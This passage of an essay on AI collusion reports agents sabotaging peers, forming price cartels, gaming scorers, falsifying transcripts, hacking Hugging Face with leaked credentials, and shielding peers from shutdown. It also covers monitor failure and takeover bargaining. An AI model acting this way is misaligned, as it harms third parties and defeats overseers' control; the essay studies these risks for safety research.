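The first AI can raise its offer as well. The two AIs expect 0.8 between them, and the first needs to keep only 0.05 to be no worse off than under human control, so it could promise the second up to 0.75. Humans could also offer the second AI up to 0.75, while leaving the first its 0.05, before they would do better to risk the AIs cooperating against them. Neither side can outbid the other, so the second AI's choice depends on whose promise it believes. If it thinks its partner has only an even chance of honouring the 0.75, that promise is worth less to it than a reliable 0.4 from humans.

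Humans gain an advantage if fighting is destructive. Suppose a takeover attempt would destroy a tenth of everything, whoever won. The first AI could then offer at most 0.67, while humans could offer up to 0.77. Peaceful bargains usually have this advantage over wars, which is one reason to take deals with AIs seriously.

Making promises credible may be the hardest part of any agreement, including the deals between humans and AIs that Redwood Research proposed. A bargain that suits both sides today may not suit an AI that becomes ten times as powerful next year, and humans can foresee this when they make the bargain. Humans already have contracts and courts that could help an AI trust them to pay, at least if they agree to let AIs use those institutions. Two AIs plotting in secret have no court, so they depend more on being able to predict each other.

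Some AIs might side with humans without being offered anything in return. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences all have aims that exclude human welfare, but some real AIs might be partly aligned. A partly aligned AI that valued human control at 0.5 and a takeover attempt at 0.4 would refuse to join the attempt. It would only need to share human values closely enough to prefer human control to the gamble of a takeover.

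A reader of Drexler's 2022 version argued that AIs partly aligned with the same humans would form a coalition because their aims overlap, whereas fully misaligned AIs share only an enemy. The partly aligned AIs' flaws might even cancel out. If one AI wanted to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wanted to preserve them but force more pleasure on them, the natural compromise would be to preserve humans and leave their pleasure alone. The reader compared this coalition to the Allies in the Second World War. Others pointed out that the Soviet Union, which did much of the Allied fighting, was not a democracy.

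Like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for safety in numbers, this hope is much weaker if the AIs are copies of one model, or if the sympathetic ones can't expose or stop the rest.

### Two debaters or a large group

One position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's is that whether AIs collude depends on their number and arrangement. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the AI researcher davidad finds Drexler's arguments convincing but thinks that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large group of systems. davidad agrees with Yudkowsky about an unconstrained game between two AIs, and expects the probability of collusion in that case to approach 1 as the AIs become superintelligent.

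Here davidad is thinking of debate, a safety proposal in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Both debaters may have aims outside the debate, and misleading the judge might serve them both, so their interests may not be zero-sum even though one side wins only if the other loses. Each has only one partner to predict, and there is no third AI to expose them.

Drexler argued that larger groups are harder to hold together if they need every member. In a group of 20, an AI that is 95% sure that each partner will cooperate is only 38% sure that all 19 will, if their choices are independent. Each member also gains less. If 20 AIs share an expected 0.8 equally, each gets 0.04, so humans could win one over for slightly more than that, provided the other AIs didn't learn of the offer and offer that AI more. With two AIs, humans would have to offer more than 0.4.

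These advantages disappear if the AIs can predict each other nearly perfectly. At 99.9% confidence in each partner, an AI in the group of 20 is 98% sure that all 19 others will cooperate. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky is about whether designers can keep that confidence low in systems much smarter than themselves.

davidad also proposes giving AIs jobs in which colluding would achieve very little. A program might search for a plan that provably meets a set of safety requirements, with AIs only suggesting where to look first. Good suggestions would make the search faster. Bad ones would make it slower, but they couldn't make the program accept an unsafe plan. This avoids having to guess whether AIs will cooperate. It works only for problems that people can state with mathematical precision, though, and a flaw in the stated requirements would still let a dangerous plan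 through.

### Clashing goals and cartels in experiments

Experiments with current agents provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model work on one piece of software written in Python. It told each copy to rewrite the software in a different programming language and didn't mention the other copies. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model it tested.

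With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. Critics of Yudkowsky's view would expect much the same from AIs with incompatible goals.

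With a more capable model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some of these, one agent first won by force and then undid its victory. Greater ability doesn't fully explain the truces, because agents running the most capable models often locked others out before making peace. Anthropic suspects that making peace depends partly on whether an agent considers what the others are trying to do and whether it has the judgement to stop or defer to a human when the situation is unclear.

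When agents made peace, they often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Several Mythos 5 groups instead agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

The tournament is a small, harmless version of what Yudkowsky predicts. Agents with incompatible goals found a procedure they all trusted and stuck to its result without asking their users. But the agents couldn't have satisfied all three users, and they were copies of one model, which probably made agreement easier.

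Cartels formed even more easily in another Anthropic experiment, where between three and eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Each agent paid 10 for the product, and competition would normally push the price down towards that cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by using a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

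These sellers had competing interests and still cooperated at the expense of a third party, as Ruthenis would expect. But cooperating was fairly easy for them, because each could see at once whether another had cut its price and could respond in the next round. AIs trying to take control from humans would probably have no such rounds in which to practice.

How developers train a model also affects whether it forms cartels. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, some Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Current models' willingness to collude therefore isn't a fixed result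 of their intelligence. But the training that encouraged it had a sensible purpose, and developers will want agents that other agents can't easily exploit.

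## What 1,200 AI agents did in July 2026

The cartels and truces in Anthropic's experiments involved at most eight agents, in set-ups that researchers had designed. In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents worked together for five days on projects that no human had given them. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

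### Impossible tasks and a shared store

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, with no access to the internet or to the other agents.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into using the stated weakness, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

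All the agents could install software from one shared store, which wasn't built to keep its users apart. Some noticed traces of other agents there, and one realised it could leave notes for them. On the evening of 8 July, that agent asked for help with its impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

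Those 1,200 were no more than 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, if it launched at least 20,000. Most of them found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they weren't a random sample, and figures on how readily they cooperated mostly describe agents that were already misbehaving.

About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

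Agents had also been leaving notes in the store since May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the store in early July, but its security leaders had not understood what the notes were. Agents had a new board running within two days of the restart, because erasing the notes had not changed the model's tendency to write them.

### From a request for help to an attack

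Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting it, because the scorer in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check this, so they spent most of the next four days trying to get past the check they expected.

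The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scoring. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to help.

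Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours around the start of the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

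The speed of the attack is less alarming under the threshold model than it looks. In that model, each system has to commit before it knows whether enough others will. Here one agent acted first, alone, and the rest joined after seeing that it worked. Each new discovery was useful even if no other agent joined. The attack shows how fast agents will join something that is already working, but it is much weaker evidence that they would start something that fails badly unless hundreds of them start together.

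### Roles, vetoes and signatures

The agent that started the board was running low on the computation OpenAI had allowed it. When a newcomer appeared with the same task and a much larger allowance, the first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to the newcomer. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the group didn't depend on one leader.

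The agents also developed rules for sharing things. One agent could "own" a file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a team's shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

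The rules often failed. One agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked others to hold off. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking everyone else's and that the agent had ignored requests to pause them.

Some habits spread without an order from a coordinator. By 9 July the list of messages had grown unwieldy, and one agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later a second agent, apparently independently, set up its own mailbox and told others to post there. By the next day it held a dozen messages. Other agents then created their own, and at least one noted in its reasoning that it was copying a new convention.

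Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had signed 429 messages, well under 1% of the total. At least one agent obeyed a signed order without checking the signature.

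These agents mostly trusted strangers by default, unlike the AIs in Yudkowsky's account of cooperation, which work out whether they can rely on one another. In one exchange, an agent decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Trusting strangers this readily lets a group form quickly but also leaves it open to sabotage. A human who had found the board in time could probably have posted a convincing order to stop.

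### Agents that risked their own tasks

In one series of the experiments that put agents' own tasks at risk, agents left behind a small program to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers. OpenAI shut each agent down when it submitted, so the agent gained nothing by doing this, and a mistake could make it fail its task. All the attempts on 10 July failed. On 11 July an agent with technical help from half a dozen others sent back part of the command that started the scorer.

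The agent that had first suggested these experiments withdrew from its own minutes before it was going to submit its program. It judged that what the others would learn did not justify the risk of failing, and deleted the program.

Other agents were less careful to protect themselves. One volunteered to test whether a deliberate crash would give it a fresh start, and never posted again. The others asked where it was, then warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. After a colleague pressed it to keep its word, it seems to have run the experiment.

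Many of the volunteers called themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag in a forbidden way and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Self-interest could explain why such an agent gave in to a recruiter, but not why Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the others, or why agents rarely traded favours openly. Many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and wrote that they were helping their "peers" or the "collective".

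Training is the most likely reason. OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and believes their habit of improvising unofficial channels developed from this training. In one of the research model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common as training went on.

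### What the investigators could check

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. The set of about 285 transcripts they had on their first visit turned out to contain only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI supplied the rest for their third visit.

Even in the fuller set, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was an obvious small test, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and classifying.

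The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their agreement with the company excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices.

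### Why agents joined the attack

The investigators had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the hour when most agents joined. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
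| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The AI also picked a main motive for each agent. It was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and those two motives are often hard to separate.

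Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping others. This can be consistent with the sacrifices described above, because most of these agents needed a way to fool the scorer, and finding one would help everyone with an impossible task. An agent could therefore help itself and the group at once, so unselfishness mattered less for the attack than for the dangerous experiments.

The 66 agents that sought credentials or infrastructure matter more to the wider argument, because they fit Bostrom's expectation that AIs with many different goals will seek resources. Their final aim was only to pass a test, but they tried to get general-purpose access to computers, often with no clear idea of how it would help.

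### Refusals, and no warnings

Agents often recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. OpenAI quotes two that walked away, one of which may be the same agent. Since over 90% of the 533 agents joined, at most about 50 stayed out, and some of those were busy with their own tasks.

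More agents objected to particular methods. One with access to an email account proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for the data, and invited the board to consent or veto. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. These agents seem to have had some ethical limits, but the limits were inconsistent and rarely stopped the attack.

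None of the agents tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to report, since no user was present, and didn't look for other channels. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

None of the 1,200 agents reported. If they had decided independently, that would put the reporting rate below about 0.25%. But nearly all were copies of one model in similar situations, reading the same messages. If their choices carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the result would be consistent with a reporting rate as high as 26%.

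At most six agents, or 0.5%, considered reporting to a human. Even if each of those six had been 39% likely to go through with it, there would have been a 5% chance that none did. So the agents may not have been especially loyal to one another, since most of them never considered telling a human. This explanation is more hopeful than loyalty, because developers could train agents to consider reporting and give them an obvious place to send reports.

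### The incident and Drexler's conditions

The cheating began without collusion. Impossible tasks and the model's persistence led agents to look for shortcuts before they knew that others existed. The attack on Hugging Face did involve collusion. Many agents took part because others were doing so, so the attack can be compared with the six conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion easier or harder.

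The group's large size helped it, although Drexler expects a large number of systems to make collusion harder. Suppose each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding usable credentials. A group of ten would find some about 5% of the time, and a group of 1,200 almost always would.

The reason is his second condition, how sensitive the collusion is to a holdout. An agent that refused to join the attack just left it with one fewer participant. Only a warning to humans could have stopped the whole group, and no agent had the job of giving one.

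The agents were not very diverse. They all came from one company, and about 95% ran on the same model. Their tasks differed, but most faced the same obstacle, and none stood to gain by exposing the others, whereas the AI critics in Drexler's proposal would have had a reason to speak up.

OpenAI had allowed the agents no contact with each other, but they communicated through a piece of ordinary infrastructure that nobody had thought of as a channel. This result most damages Drexler's argument, which assumes that designers control what each system can learn from the others.

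Some agents ran for days under stable names, so they dealt with each other repeatedly. The repetition may not have mattered much, because these agents mostly helped without asking for anything in return.

The board also gave the agents common knowledge, but it spread mistakes just as effectively. For days, agents passed on the belief that the scorer was strict, although submitting one flag and checking the result would have disproved it.

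Five of the six conditions therefore favoured collusion, and the sixth, the number of agents, gave no protection because only some of them needed to collude. That fits Drexler's account of when collusion happens, but it counts against his claim that people can "readily" avoid it, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and failed. The incident doesn't test the arrangement he recommends, because nobody had set different models to check these agents' work and rewarded them for finding fault.

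### Why it was not a treacherous turn

The agents were trying to pass a test, whereas in a treacherous turn the AI's aims conflict with human control itself. The agents gained far more access than they needed, but Wijk and colleagues found them using it to learn about the scorer and improve their methods of cheating.

They also broke the rules as soon as they found a way, rather than waiting until they were strong. There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared store in the same way, and the staff on duty advised that it didn't have to stop.

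The agents also made little effort to deceive people. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They didn't hide their reasoning, and a human who read it would have found the whole scheme. They often evaded automated security checks that blocked their next step. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were small, such as giving a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

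Nobody was reading that reasoning at the time. OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is probably optimistic. In any case, these agents were in a monitoring gap that OpenAI had left, whereas a treacherous AI would have looked for a gap and timed its attempt to fit.

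Finally, the agents had learned in training to work with other agents. An agent that found its peers' messages and started helping was doing something its developers normally reward, though they hadn't allowed it there. This makes the cooperation less sinister, but it would be just as useful to a group with worse aims. A treacherous turn by many systems requires them to find one another, divide the work and keep quiet, and these agents did all three without planning to.

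One later episode is relevant to whether an AI can rely on its successors. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found tools and keys that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Redwood Research had argued that an early misaligned AI would struggle to make a deal with a later one. In this case no deal was needed, because the later agents found the earlier agents' work useful.

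### Other message boards

In September a team including the researcher Sydney Von Arx reported a second large message board, on a public German wiki. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 different names posted about 18,000 messages there over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions, and discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it.

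Cooperation on the wiki seems to have been shallower. The wiki averaged about five messages per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board, though one agent may have used several names. Von Arx and colleagues' best guess is that the wiki agents were looking things up on the web in a timed task and were allowed to read pages but not write on them.

Days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had identified the additional sites. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. The July agents may have gone as far as they did because their hacking tasks were impossible, but agents have evidently also found one another during ordinary work.

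## Whether AIs watching AIs weaken the worry

No monitor was reading the agents' messages in the July 2026 case. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) mentions a similar case from September, when 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation, again over an unmonitored channel. So neither case shows how groups of agents behave when another AI is monitoring them. Monitors could make a joint defection much harder, or they could give humans unjustified confidence.

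### What a monitor adds

Bostrom's AI succeeds partly because it is cleverer and faster than the humans watching it. An AI monitor of equal ability removes most of that advantage. It can read everything the other AIs write, which people can't, and it can recognise any trick it could have come up with itself.

A monitor also adds another party that must go along with a plot. Suppose an attempt needs three of five systems, each independently 60% likely to defect. The chance that at least three defect is 68%. If a monitor must also stay silent, and is 60% likely to do so, the attempt's chance falls to 41%. With three such monitors, any of which could raise the alarm, it falls to 15%. Drexler wanted this effect from a single honest critic.

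Monitoring also makes it risky for plotting AIs to message each other. The July agents sent about 70,000 messages and files. If a monitor had only a one in 10,000 chance of recognising each as part of a plot, the chance of exposure would have been 99.9%. Systems that fear exposure can communicate less, but that makes it harder to divide the work or agree on when to act.

Monitoring also makes waiting riskier for the AI. In the earlier example, striking at once was worth 30 and waiting a year was worth about 90. If a monitor has a 3% chance each month of discovering the AI's aims, and discovery leaves the AI with nothing, waiting is worth only about 62. At 10% a month, it is worth about 25, so the AI does better to strike at once. Humans would still face an attempt, but its chance of success would be 30% instead of 90%.

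Monitoring mainly hinders AIs that have to communicate to conspire, and copies of one model may not need to communicate. It therefore works best against conspiracies among different models, which were already the hardest kind to sustain.

### When monitors miss the same thing

Several monitors are much less useful if they share a weakness. Suppose each of n monitors misses a plot with probability m. With probability c they succeed or fail as one, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that all of them miss the plot is then

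cm + (1 − c)mⁿ.

If three monitors each miss 10% of plots and are fully independent, all three miss 0.1%. If they succeed or fail as one 30% of the time, all three miss 3.1%, about 30 times as many. Starting from that case, some improvements help much more than others:

| Monitors | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|
| Three monitors, m = 10%, c = 30% | 3.1% |
| Ten monitors instead of three | 3.0% |
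| Each misses 5% instead of 10% | 1.5% |
| c is 10% instead of 30% | 1.1% |

Adding monitors barely helps because the first term, cm, stays the same however many there are.

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two monitors' errors, which researchers can measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If c were 0.56 and three monitors each missed 10% of plots, all three would miss the same 5.6% of plots.

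The formula is too pessimistic for larger panels. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it contradicts it. On average the models were wrong about a third of the time, with an error correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, while the formula predicts about 127. Evidently, real models share many errors in smaller groups, not only across the whole panel. Some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree. Even so, the nine votes carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

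Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found this pattern even among models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The developer may matter less for the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. A company that buys its monitor from a competitor may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

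Similar models also judge one another generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. The study shows only a correlation, but a monitor could easily find a suspect's reasoning sound because the monitor would have reasoned the same way.

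A weaker monitor can sometimes add more than a second strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a company has a strong monitor that misses 10% of plots and adds an equally strong one with a correlation of 0.56, 6.0% of plots get past both. If it instead adds a weak one that misses 34% but has a correlation of 0.07, 4.4% get past both. The weak monitor would probably raise more false alarms, though, and might be unable to detect a sophisticated plot.

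A low average correlation isn't always reassuring either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average can fall even while majority votes become less reliable. All these studies also measured honest mistakes on ordinary questions, and monitors could share more misses when a capable system is trying to hide something from them.

### Whether models protect one another

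A monitor may also notice a problem and keep quiet. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication of work by Potter and colleagues, tested whether models protect other AI agents from being shut down. The model either graded another agent's work, knowing that an honest grade would get that agent shut down, or managed the server that held the agent's weights. The experimenters varied the two agents' history of working together, summarised as a trust score between 2.1 and 9.5 out of 10.

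Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. They generally did so more often for agents they had worked well with. The replication found the same trend in most scenarios across five models, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more than the human. This counts against the idea that models feel or show a special loyalty to other AIs. They seem lenient towards anyone who would suffer from an honest report. That leniency still makes them poor monitors, and the effect of past cooperation is a reason not to let a monitor build a long history with the agents it checks.

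When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions in these experiments, its written reasoning almost always acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification. A second monitor reading that reasoning would have had a good chance of catching the violation.

Agents that check each other can also end up approving everything. *PROVE* (2026) describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents repeatedly reviewed each other's work. The rules let an agent accept the work only after seeing a complete log, but the log was too long to send under the message limit. In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents began accepting each other's work anyway. This is a fairly mild form of collusion. The reward favoured accurate verdicts, and in *PROVE*'s version of the task the other agent's work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it was usually a good guess.

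Some agents refuse to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, secretly invited agents to steer a committee's vote and told them the decision was theirs. Of the 2,362 agents whose choice was clear, 560 refused and 1,802 joined. An agent that refuses may still not warn a human. None of the July agents did, and none of these experiments set out to measure how often an agent would.

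### A model investigating its own copies

The investigation of the July incident put an AI monitor in the awkward position of examining its own copies. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. In the largest set they received, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, about a tenth, came from other instances of Sol.

The Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but individual messages made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer to Sol on many points. They took some time to notice several of its mistakes and expect that others remain. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators worried that this might have made the agents' deception look more innocent, or their coordination more impressive, than it was.

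The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. AI agents sometimes lie, and instances of Sol had cooperated with others in activity they knew to be unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might also have made the Sol agents doing the analysis more likely to think of colluding with other agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

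Sol seems unlikely to have concealed evidence on a large scale, because it helped find much of the damaging evidence, including transcripts that agents had falsified. A few convenient omissions are much harder to rule out. A different model could have reread a sample of the transcripts, though the correlations above suggest that it would have shared some of Sol's blind spots.

The investigators say the work would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. But people who rely on a monitor may relax their own checks too far. Suppose human reviewers working alone catch 60% of plots, and a monitor catches 80%. If the reviewers stay as careful as before and their misses are independent of the monitor's, only 8% of plots escape both. If they relax and catch only 10%, 18% escape, still far fewer than the 40% they would miss alone. But if the monitor is part of the plot, the relaxed reviewers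 are the only check, and 90% escape. On these figures, relaxed reviewers with a monitor miss more plots than careful reviewers without one if the monitor has more than about a 31% chance of being part of the plot.

A few misaligned monitors can do more harm than many aligned workers can prevent. Imagine 1,000 working agents, 900 of them aligned, and three monitors that are all misaligned. If nobody has asked the 900 to look for trouble, they do little to stop the other 100. If each of the 900 had even a one in 1,000 chance of noticing the plot and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 59%. The reports would have to go directly to humans, not through the three monitors.

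### Agents that know they are watched

Monitoring might deter agents even when it catches few of them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this with two copies of a small DeepSeek model that set prices as competing sellers. The copies couldn't exchange messages, but each saw the prices and could gradually learn to keep them high. The researchers scored the result on a scale where 0 means the profits of normal competition and 1 means the profits of a monopoly. They ran 300 rounds of the game 20 times for each version of the instructions:

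| What the instructions added | Average collusion score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | 0.44 |
| Someone will monitor your behaviour | 0.28 |
| Someone will monitor your thoughts | 0.44 |
| Someone will monitor both | 0.28 |

Warnings about behaviour may have helped, but this is uncertain because the margins of error ranged from 0.14 to 0.23. A third AI that could fine the sellers lowered the score only to 0.39. These results come from a small model, and GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions not to collude.

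The same study casts doubt on monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. The researchers adjusted the model's internal state so that its collusion score ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. Across that range, a judge model that read the sellers' reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34%. Seven judge models failed to track the change. The adjustment was artificial, and may itself have caused the mismatch between what the model wrote and what it did. But matching a rival's price takes very little planning, so the model may have no plan to write down. The July agents, by contrast, were planning a complicated attack and described it openly in their reasoning.

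### Reading a model's internal state

Yudkowsky objects that AIs built to detect deception have to reason about deception. A monitor that can work out how a group of AIs would hide a plot has much of the knowledge it would need to join one. That knowledge doesn't give it a motive, just as learning how fraud works doesn't make an auditor want to commit it. But if the monitor is already misaligned, training it to detect deception makes it more dangerous.

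One partial answer is to use a detector too simple to plot, such as a probe. A probe is a small statistical classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. It has no aims, so the other agents can't bargain with it.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random colluding group above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1 on a task it hadn't been trained on, a card game in which colluders passed signals through ordinary table talk. After seeing examples from the committee task, Claude Sonnet read transcripts of the card games and caught 11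 of 20 colluding groups.

The probes were worse at detecting collusion when nobody had asked the AIs to collude. People also need the probes most in these cases, since in one such test only two of 229 colluding groups mentioned their coordination in the transcript.

Mohsin and Rahman found a likely reason for the difference. They added agents that received the same secret instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them, and the published type of probe couldn't tell the two groups apart. It had learned to recognise agents that had been given secret instructions. A probe trained with refusers as examples separated the groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was processing.

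A probe that trained only on agents' free choices did better, scoring 0.73 without the instructions, so the model does seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. In normal use, this probe caught 45% of attempts at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, about one alarm in 23 would be real. People could easily check 23 short committee discussions to find one plot, but not 23 transcripts as long as those from July.

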